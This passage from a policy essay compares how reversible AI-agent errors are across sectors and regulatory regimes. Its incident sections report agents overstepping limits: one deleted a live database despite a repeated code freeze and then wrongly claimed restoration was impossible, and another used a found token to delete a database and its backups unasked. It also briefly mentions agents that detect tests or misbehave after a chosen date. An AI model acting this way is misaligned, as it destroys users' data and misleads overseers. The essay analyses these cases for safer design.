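Ignoring repair makes sense because a company could otherwise argue that a wrongful arrest is reversible, since the police release the person and pay compensation. The exclusion suits a list, where the only question is whether a use needs strict duties, but it is too coarse for ranking harmful uses against one another.

It also affects how the rules can loosen. The Commission may remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as overall protection does not fall, and it applies the same criteria when it decides. Companies that learned to prevent more errors would have a case for removal, but they would get no credit under the reversibility criterion for learning to repair the damage faster.

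### Oversight without a time limit

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system may act without prior approval if people can oversee it effectively. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context. Supervisors must be able to detect anomalies, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it in a safe state.

Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly they must be able to do this. The invented waterworks with a time margin of −45 seconds has an alarm, a trained operator and a working valve, so it might pass a checklist based on the article even though contaminated water reaches people's homes before the valve closes. A regulator could reasonably reply that such oversight is not effective, but would have to supply the timing test.

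Article 14 requires prior approval only when an AI identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the waiver is available where the harm may be hardest to undo.

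Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The start dates have nothing to do with reversibility. The duties apply to recruitment tools eight months before they apply to AI medical devices, although an overdose caused by a device is harder to undo than a rejected job application.

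Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company can therefore avoid the duties for a while by launching in November 2027 instead of January 2028. This rewards early handover, whereas the economic argument for waiting would favour later handover. How long the exemption lasts may depend on whether replacing the underlying AI model counts as a significant design change.

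### Canada's scale

In Canada, harm to health or rights can count as reversible. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to assess the impact of an automated decision system before using it and to publish the results. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the requirement covers systems that only help an officer decide.

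The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* produces a score that places a system on one of four impact levels, each with its own safeguards. An older version describes decisions with little or no impact as "reversible and brief" and those with a very high impact as "irreversible and perpetual". In the current version, the government also takes account of the context and the data.

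The directive comes closest to an order of sectors because every department uses the same scale, so an official could compare an error in a tax refund with one in an immigration case. But a department may go ahead with any use, even an irreversible one, once it has the safeguards for that use's level. It does not have to wait for evidence from reversible uses. The directive also covers only federal administrative decisions, which leaves out most of what banks and power companies do.

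Combining reversibility with duration can also be misleading, because a long harm can be more reversible than a short one. If a pension is wrongly withheld for ten years, repaying it with interest at least partly reverses the harm, but a night in a police cell cannot be undone.

### Singapore's approval points

Singapore's framework is guidance for organisations that use AI agents. In version 1.5, from May 2026, IMDA separates the factors that make an error worse from those that make it more likely. The first group includes reversibility, data sensitivity and how much error the field can tolerate. The second includes autonomy and task complexity. This separation helps prevent people from treating a low error rate as proof that errors will be mild. But IMDA gives no formula for combining the factors, and each organisation decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

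IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. It also suggests approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. If no approver is available, the system should refuse by default. Refusing is safe for a payment, but it would have been a poor default in Spain in 2025, when the grid needed more reactors connected within seconds.

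The listed approval points depend on the type of action rather than the harm it could cause, so an email that could be corrected with a second one needs the same approval as a permanent deletion. To detect rubber-stamping, IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. A low overrule rate may also mean that the agent makes few mistakes, so planting known errors would be a clearer test.

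One of IMDA's examples partly reverses the intended grading. In CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese company Tencent, approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can be permanent for that command or project. People can usually undo an edit, but some shell commands delete files for good, so the longer approval may cover the less reversible action. To reduce this risk, CodeBuddy asks for approval again when a command looks suspicious.

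### How Dayos sorts its IT requests

The framework's most detailed use of reversibility comes from Dayos, a company that automates business software. It replaced its own IT helpdesk system with an AI agent, which took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. Before the launch, Dayos scored every type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

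| Share of requests | Examples | Severity and reversibility | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Low severity, fully reversible | Propose a solution and adjust it until the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample "biweekly" |
| 30% | Changes to accounting codes, failed connections between systems | Moderate severity, partly reversible | Find the cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
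| 10% | Software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | High severity, limited reversibility | Nothing |

Out of 1,000 requests, engineers would handle 100 themselves and review the agent's proposals for 300. The other 600 would involve no engineer. The user confirms the solution in those cases, but this is not an independent check because the user is the one who wants the password or access.

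Reversing an action doesn't always undo its harm, which Dayos overlooks when it reasons that errors in these 600 requests do no lasting damage because every action is reversible. Suppose an impostor persuades the agent to reset an employee's password. Dayos can reset it again in a minute, but the impostor may already have copied the payroll file. If "biweekly" means every two weeks, the impostor has the account for a week on average before the next audit, which may not include the case. A message to the employee's registered phone after every reset could shorten that delay to minutes. Ghanem's criteria for software security cover attackers, but none of Dayos's three questions does.

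The groups are also based on the assumption that more severe errors are harder to undo. None of the three covers a minor error that nobody can undo, such as permanently deleting an old draft, or a serious one that people can soon fix, such as locking the whole company out of its email for ten minutes. Such cases may be rare at a helpdesk, but they matter when comparing sectors. The flash crash of 2010, for example, was severe, yet most share prices recovered within half an hour.

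Dayos plans to reconsider some of the closed 10% once better safeguards have proven effective in real use. An agent that never makes security changes produces no evidence of how well it would handle them, though engineers could collect some by comparing its proposals with the changes they made themselves.

### Gradual roll-out in one government

IMDA also recommends introducing agents gradually, starting with trained users, trusted tools or lower-risk internal systems. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, began doing this with programming agents in October 2025. In the first phase, only its own staff could use the agents, and only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and had less access to data. The agents could not use MCP servers, which connect an agent to outside tools and data.

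The second phase, which was just beginning when IMDA described it, adds developers in other agencies, then outside contractors, and allows approved connections a few at a time. GovTech also now lets users run agents in an isolated environment, where the agents need approval for fewer commands, so containment partly replaces prior approval.

Lessons from a lower-risk setting do come before use in a higher-risk one, so this is a real sequence, but it covers only one kind of work in one government. The order also depends on whom GovTech can train and how exposed a system is, so reversibility matters only indirectly.

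The framework also touches on whether the handover itself can be reversed. IMDA warns that agents may take over the entry-level tasks that new staff learn from, leaving nobody able to do critical work by hand when the agents fail. It advises organisations to identify the core skills of each job and keep people trained in them, but does not make this a condition of handing over the work.

### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

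To grade an action by its reversibility, people have to know what harm it could do. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues that this is impossible for the gravest risks, because nobody can list every way agents might cause a global catastrophe or observe enough of the world to see one coming. Osogami would therefore regulate how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement.

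Developers would first exclude actions that are dangerous in themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon. The remaining actions are normally harmless one at a time, but a sequence of thousands might not be. The regulator could allow an agent to take T actions in a row, say 100, once there was enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions were very safe. The developer would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence from shorter sequences. Steps with no outside effect, such as the agent's internal reasoning, would not need to count towards the limit.

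Knight Capital's failure shows the appeal of this idea. Its router made 4 million trades in 45 minutes. At that average rate, a limit of 10,000 trades would have stopped it in about seven seconds, before anyone knew what was wrong.

In other cases the number of actions is a poor measure of danger. One wrong launch from a Patriot battery can kill a crew. An insulin pump that adjusts the dose every 8 to 12 minutes takes 120 to 180 actions a day, so with a limit of 100 the wearer would have to approve doses every day, possibly at night. Osogami would allow different limits for different kinds of agents and exclude actions that are too dangerous on their own. But to set those limits and exclusions, someone has to judge how much harm each action can do, so the limit cannot replace the four criteria.

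The evidence would also be hard to collect. With ten permitted actions, there are 1,000 sequences of three actions and ten billion sequences of ten actions, so testers could try only a small sample. Osogami warns that an agent might recognise a test, or behave well until a date it has chosen. Safe short sequences would then be weak evidence about longer ones. Osogami presents the proposal as a baseline for further research, and has no solution yet for agents that end up working together by chance.

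The limit is more useful when combined with reversibility. Suppose an agent can refund up to $50 at a time and make 200 refunds before a person checks them. It can wrongly pay out at most $10,000, the product of the two numbers, and halving either one halves that amount. Christiano uses this product to define low-stakes decisions.

### Who could set an order across sectors

No single body has authority over the whole order. Utah's waiver covers one product at a time, Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, and the international guidance for grids is only advice to grid owners. The European Commission can add uses in several sectors to Annex III, but only within the areas already listed there. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each have three months to block any addition, with a possible extension of three more.

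The US Congress could go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals as they stood on 4 December: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before companies release an advanced model, while FRONTIER is the least prescriptive. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

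All three focus on models, but an order of handover has to distinguish between tasks. The same model may schedule meetings and advise a grid operator, and a regulator that blocks the model or approves it without conditions makes the same decision for both uses. A licence could in principle list the tasks in which the model may act without prior approval, but the regulator would then need the expertise of health, finance and energy regulators as well as its own.

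The July version of FRONTIER scaled its duties to the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That makes sense for finding the most powerful models, but a small company can also run an agent that doses patients.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is still only a proposal, and its central principle, that people must always keep control of AI, could mean very different things. Requiring people to approve each action in advance would prevent an AI from doing the work of an insulin pump or a protective relay, while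 requiring only an off switch would allow almost anything, including a weapon that nobody can stop in time.

Disclosure of incidents could do more to help order the sectors than the principle of control. A grid regulator deciding whether to let an AI model act alone needs to know how the same model failed in banks and hospitals, possibly in other countries. To be comparable, incident reports would have to record how long each failure went unnoticed, how long it took to stop and how much of the harm people could undo. A government could require this of its existing regulators now, much as Canada requires its departments to use a common scale.

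## What order the cases support

Regulators do not yet collect incident reports in a common form, so a comparison across sectors has to mix measured times with estimates. The table below compares eight tasks from the earlier cases. Most tasks can go wrong in several ways, so each row covers only one error. Assumed figures are marked "est."

| Task and error | Time-to-harm | Detection delay | Override time | Time margin | Can people undo the harm? | Fallback |
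|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT request: a wrong password reset locks an employee out | 60 min (est.) | 5 min (est.) | 10 min (est.) | 45 min | Mostly | Helpdesk staff |
| Prescription renewal, phase two: the drug has become unsafe | 14 days (est.) | 2 days (est.) | 3 days (est.) | 9 days | Partly, depending on the drug | A doctor |
| Insulin dosing: an unneeded dose while the wearer is awake | 81 min (est.) | 60 min (est.) | 5 min (est.) | 16 min | Partly, if someone treats it in time | Ordinary insulin treatment |
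| Radiation dosing, Therac-25: an overdose | 0.3 s | 0 s (est.) | 1 s (est.) | −0.7 s | No | None during the dose |
| Order routing, Knight: losses exceed the firm's cash | 36 min (est.) | 5 min (est.) | 40 min (est.) | −9 min | Partly | Rival brokers |
| Load shedding, Ohio: a necessary cut does not happen | 60 min | 40 min | 30 min (est.) | −10 min | Partly | Crews sent out to switch by hand |
| Missile defence: a shot at a friendly aircraft | 15 s (est.) | 15 s (est.) | 10 s (est.) | −10 s | No | The crew, firing by hand |
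| Nuclear launch on a false alarm | 0 s | Minutes (est.) | No override exists | Always negative | No | Leaders with launch authority |

The load-shedding row counts a failure to shed load, because needlessly cutting off some customers is a milder error that staff can usually correct by reconnecting them. Knight began losing money at once, so its row uses a larger harm, the point at which losses at the average rate would have used up its cash. The zero for the Therac-25 assumes an operator who sees the true dose instantly, but the hospital in Yakima took about a year to recognise its first overdose.

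### Two rankings

One rule ranks the tasks by reversibility first. It sorts them into three groups, according to whether people can undo most, part or none of the harm, and then orders the tasks within each group by time margin. The opposite rule ranks by time margin first and uses reversibility only to break ties.

| Task | Reversibility first | Time margin first | Time margin first, all negative margins tied |
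|---|---|---|---|
| IT request | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Prescription renewal | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin dosing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Order routing | 4 | 6 | 4–5 |
| Load shedding | 5 | 7 | 4–5 |
| Radiation dosing | 6 | 4 | 6–8 |
| Missile defence | 7 | 5 | 6–8 |
| Nuclear launch | 8 | 8 | 6–8 |

Insulin dosing and nuclear launch rank the same under both rules, but the other six tasks move, and some of the moves make no sense. Ranking by time margin puts the Therac-25 ahead of Knight's order routing, because the Therac-25 fell short by 0.7 seconds and Knight by nine minutes. But a smaller shortfall does not mean less danger, since Knight could have closed its gap with a written rule on when to disconnect the router, while no training would let an operator notice and stop an overdose within 0.3 seconds.

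The size of a negative margin shows only how much faster the supervisor would have to be. The last column therefore treats all negative margins as equal, and the result is nearly the same as ranking by reversibility first. Only IT requests and prescription renewals clearly change places. (Order routing and load shedding are one minute apart, which is far too little to separate them when the figures are this rough.)

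Where the rules still disagree, ranking by reversibility first is safer, because a company can change its review schedule overnight without making a harm such as a brain haemorrhage any easier to undo. Renewals lead the time-margin-first ranking only because a doctor reviews each one within two days. If the review came at the end of the month, as might happen in phase three, the margin would fall from 9 days to −19. Renewals would then drop from first place to seventh under time margin first, but only from second to fifth under reversibility first.

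An irreversible harm doesn't matter if a supervisor prevents it every time, which is the argument for putting the margin first. But a positive margin shows only that the supervisor has enough time to prevent the harm. The American officers who nearly boarded a Chinese ship also had enough time.

Ranking sectors by reversibility works only if it leaves out minor harms. Nobody can recover an old draft that an agent has permanently deleted, but deleting drafts does not belong next to missile defence. Only harms that seriously affect someone's health, freedom, livelihood or savings should count as irreversible for the ranking.

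### Why a weighted sum can mislead

A regulator might prefer to score each task on all four criteria and add up the scores. Suppose each criterion gets from 0 to 10 points, with 10 the safest. The table compares a radiation machine that has a perfect dose display with the invented refund agent from earlier. Staff stop that agent after an hour, and the company recovers 90% of the money.

| | Time-to-harm | Observability | Override time | Reversibility | Total |
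|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation machine | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 19 |
| Refund agent | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 18 |

The radiation machine ranks first by total score, although its overdose kills the patient before anyone can press the stop button. Its 19 points come from an excellent display and an excellent stop button, neither of which helps here. Adding the scores hides that the three times belong together in a subtraction, so a good score for one can't always make up for a bad score for another.

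Counting reversibility double orders this pair correctly, by 27 points to 19, but it can still misorder other pairs. An irreversible task can score up to 30 points on the other three criteria. The weight on reversibility has to be more than 6 to ensure that such a task never outscores one whose harm is half reversible, which gets 5 points for reversibility before weighting. A sum with that weight effectively ranks tasks by reversibility first, and it's harder to explain than ranking them that way directly.

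A weighted sum is still useful for comparing tasks with similar reversibility and positive margins, such as when deciding whether an agent should start with meeting reminders or expense claims.

### What machines took over first

Sectors handed control to machines in almost the opposite order to the ranking. Machines were routing orders, shedding load, controlling radiation beams and engaging missiles long before an AI agent could handle an IT request written in ordinary language. Prescription renewals, near the top of the ranking, still needed a doctor's approval in Utah in August 2026. Of the eight tasks, only nuclear launch clearly fits its place in the ranking.

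The older machines were automated first partly because their jobs were narrow. A relay compares a few measurements, while helpdesk work requires understanding what somebody wants. Speed was also a strong reason to automate. Engineers let relays and missile-defence systems act despite negative margins because waiting for a person would often have meant not acting at all.

Human slowness is a much stronger reason to automate relays than missile defence, because staff can usually undo a relay's false alarm. The ranking should therefore allow an early handover despite a negative margin if people are too slow to do the task and the machine's false alarms are tolerable. People are too slow for missile defence, but its false alarms are not tolerable, except perhaps during a heavy attack with few friendly aircraft nearby.

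The other two cases with negative margins allowed time for a check. Treatment of a tumour can wait another minute while an independent circuit checks the beam, and a customer's order can wait a few milliseconds while a program compares it with a limit. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), some of one Knight trading group's strategies shut down automatically when losses passed a limit, but the router that failed had no similar protection.

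### Software agents go first

AI agents have mostly started in software. In Anthropic's study of what agents do, no field other than software engineering accounted for more than a few per cent of the actions. Anthropic later reported that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

The study also scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, with Claude doing the scoring. Some of the results fit the proposed order:

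| Kind of action | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Installing fixes on live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |

Agents had much more freedom with reminders than with chemicals, in line with the ranking. Cryptocurrency trading fits less well, because agents had slightly more autonomy there than with reminders, although trades are hard to reverse. Its risk score may be low because the trades were simulated, since Anthropic could not tell whether real money was involved.

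Human oversight also appeared to fall as tasks got harder, with people involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic thinks this is likely because nobody can approve every step of a long task, and because experienced users, who give agents more freedom, also give them harder work. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

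The 0.8% of actions that appeared irreversible still came to about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million. At the same rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would take eight irreversible ones daily.

Anthropic's explanation for software's lead has more to do with how easily work can be checked than with how easily errors can be undone. Programmers can run code, test it and compare versions before releasing it. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. Those fields may therefore be slower to adopt agents, even for tasks whose errors are easy to undo.

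### The Replit deletion

An accident in July 2025 showed that a field where most harm is reversible can still contain a very dangerous task. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. After nine days the agent deleted the application's live database, which, according to SaaStr, held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

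Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze depended entirely on the agent's obedience. The agent still had full access to the database, which was used for both testing and live operation. Under prior approval, software would have blocked the command until Lemkin agreed.

Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it by hand. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so its answer may simply have been a mistake.

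Lemkin was able to reverse the harm only because he tried something the agent had told him was impossible. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that was still there. Reversibility depends on someone knowing that the harm can be undone, and that knowledge has to come from outside the system that made the mistake.

Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, adding a one-click restore and giving the agent its documentation. It also announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases is the most valuable change because it works whatever the agent does. SaaStr doubts that any of the changes enforces a freeze.

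### How design moves a task up the order

In April 2026, a similar accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, led to an easily measured change. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the attached backups with a single command, causing a 30-hour outage.

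The database was on servers run by a company called Railway. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the agent had found a password-like token on the customer's computer, and that the token gave access to the whole account. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. Railway later recovered all the data from its own systems.

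Railway already gave people who deleted a database through its website 48 hours to change their minds, but the agent sent its command directly, which bypassed that delay. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent directly and to backups.

If staff notice the missing database after an hour and need another hour to find the undo command, the change raises the margin from about −2 hours to 46 hours. The service still goes down in the meantime, but the data survives. A little-used archive is less safe. If an agent deletes it at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later, the data is gone. An automatic message to the owner after every deletion would mostly solve this.

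The delay protects the data only if the agent lacks permission to cancel it. An agent whose token allows every action might delete the database and then, while cleaning up, remove the scheduled copy too. The same limit on permissions keeps a grid AI from changing protective relay settings.

Design can help with other tasks in the table too. The extra circuit on the Therac-25 replaces a supervisor who can't act in time with a device that can, and a working limit on Knight's router stops the damage from building up.

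Some tasks are harder to make reversible. A 48-hour delay would be useless in missile defence, and a launched nuclear missile cannot be recalled. Designers can narrow the conditions in which a missile defence system may fire, but this makes mistakes rarer, not reversible. A task should therefore move up the order when a change has improved its reversibility or its margin, not merely because its error rate has fallen.

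### Tasks rather than sectors

Medicine occupies second, third and sixth place when reversibility comes first. If a government ranked medicine as one sector, it would have to hold back allergy pills because of radiation machines, or let radiation machines through with the pills. Other sectors have a similar range:

| Sector | A task that could go early | A task that should wait |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Resetting a password | Deleting a live database with no undo |
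| Medicine | Renewing an allergy pill | Setting a radiation dose with no independent check |
| Finance | Disconnecting a firm's own faulty router | Sending orders with no limit |
| Electricity | Switching on a reactor when the voltage is high | Disconnecting a major line in a heatwave |
| Military | Choosing targets in an exercise without live weapons | Launching a nuclear missile |

On the four criteria, the allergy pill is more like the password than like the radiation dose. In these cases at least, tasks differ more within sectors than between them. But the cases were chosen for contrast, so they show the range but not the average. The average military task could still be more dangerous than the average helpdesk request, and a full comparison would need a sample of all the work in each sector.

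A hospital may have thousands of tasks to rank, and a regulator can't time each one. The regulator could time a few dozen typical tasks and let hospitals rank the others by matching each to the most similar timed task. Hospitals would have a reason to choose matches that favour them, so the regulator would have to check some of the choices.

The sector still matters because reversing a handover requires enough people who can take the work back. Whether enough endoscopists or line crews remain has to be assessed across a country's hospitals or power companies, not task by task. A sensible procedure is to rank tasks by their harm, then check whether the sector could take the work back before handing many of them to AI.

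### When many sectors use the same model

The table treats each task as if it would fail alone, but many AI agents may use the same model. Economists and computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of farming a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that reliance on a shared algorithm can do harm even when the algorithm doesn't fail. In the paper's model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same group of candidates. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

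Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two firms can both choose a hiring algorithm that is more accurate than human evaluators, even though they would hire better people overall if neither used it. Such an algorithm always exists if two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either ranking must still be better on average than the second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

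For example, suppose only one of three candidates is any good. A human evaluator ranks that person first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm's figures are 70%, 15% and 15%.

- **Both firms use the algorithm.** They hire the top two names on one list, so one of them gets the good candidate 70% + 15% = 85% of the time.
- **Both use human evaluators.** The first firm gets the good candidate 60% of the time. Otherwise it hires a bad one, and the second firm, with a separate list and one bad name gone, finds the good candidate 70% of the time. The total is 60% + 40% × 70% = 88%.

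Each firm still does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each firm's chance of getting the good candidate then falls from 44% to 42.5%, even though the algorithm is more accurate, because the firms no longer have a second opinion.

The loss is small in this example, and it may be small more generally. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the maximum welfare loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a hospital and a power company, because they don't compete for the same candidates. But it shows why testing each user's accuracy separately can miss a loss that appears only when several use the same model.

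### Different models, similar mistakes

Using models from different companies may be only a partial remedy, because their mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one set, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company were more alike, but accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes when they came from different companies.

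Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others and people choose it too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched, while the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

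Small models show the same pattern. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unknown quantities, and their errors correlated at about 0.64 to 0.67 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases. Here, models from the same family did not make distinguishably more similar errors than the rest. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of the correlation.

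If yes-or-no mistakes were correlated as strongly as the forecasts, a second model would be a poor check. Suppose two models each wrongly approve a dangerous action 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both approve it 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.77, both approve it about 8% of the time, so the second model catches only about a fifth of the first one's mistakes. These studies measured answers to questions, mostly from older or smaller models, and nobody knows whether the errors of agents that switch power lines or renew prescriptions would be as strongly correlated. Until someone measures this, a regulator should not count a second model as an independent safeguard.

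Monoculture also affects who bears the harm. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not every rejection was a mistake. But someone whom one model wrongly rejects can usually apply elsewhere, and that doesn't help if the other firms' models make the same error. A harm that looks reversible at one firm can therefore be much harder to reverse across a whole market.

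### Fallbacks that need electricity

Most of the fallbacks in the table need electricity. Helpdesk staff need computers, doctors need to see which drugs a patient takes, and rival brokers need a working network. The person who treats low blood sugar with juice is the main exception.

A shared model could therefore cause a failure and remove the fallback at the same time. Suppose a hospital's AI is unavailable one day a year, and a long blackout happens one day in ten years. If the two are unrelated, they coincide about once in 3,650 years. If half of the blackouts come from a fault in a model that the hospital also uses, and the same fault disables the hospital's AI, they coincide once in 20 years. The hospital could have passed separate tests of its plans for working without AI and without power, but never have tested the two together.

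Grid failures make other errors harder to correct, which seems a reason to put the grid later than its own row suggests. But there is also a reason not to leave it until last, since by then hospitals and telephone companies may have cut the staff who could have kept them running without AI, and a mistake on the grid would do more harm than it would today.

Starting early with small tasks fits both considerations. A power company could let an AI switch reactors in one region, where a device without AI could take over, and use AI only for advice on the major lines. Before the company hands over more control, the hospitals and telephone companies that depend on it should have worked through a day with neither AI nor outside power. The grid's protective relays should stay independent of any model that those organisations use.
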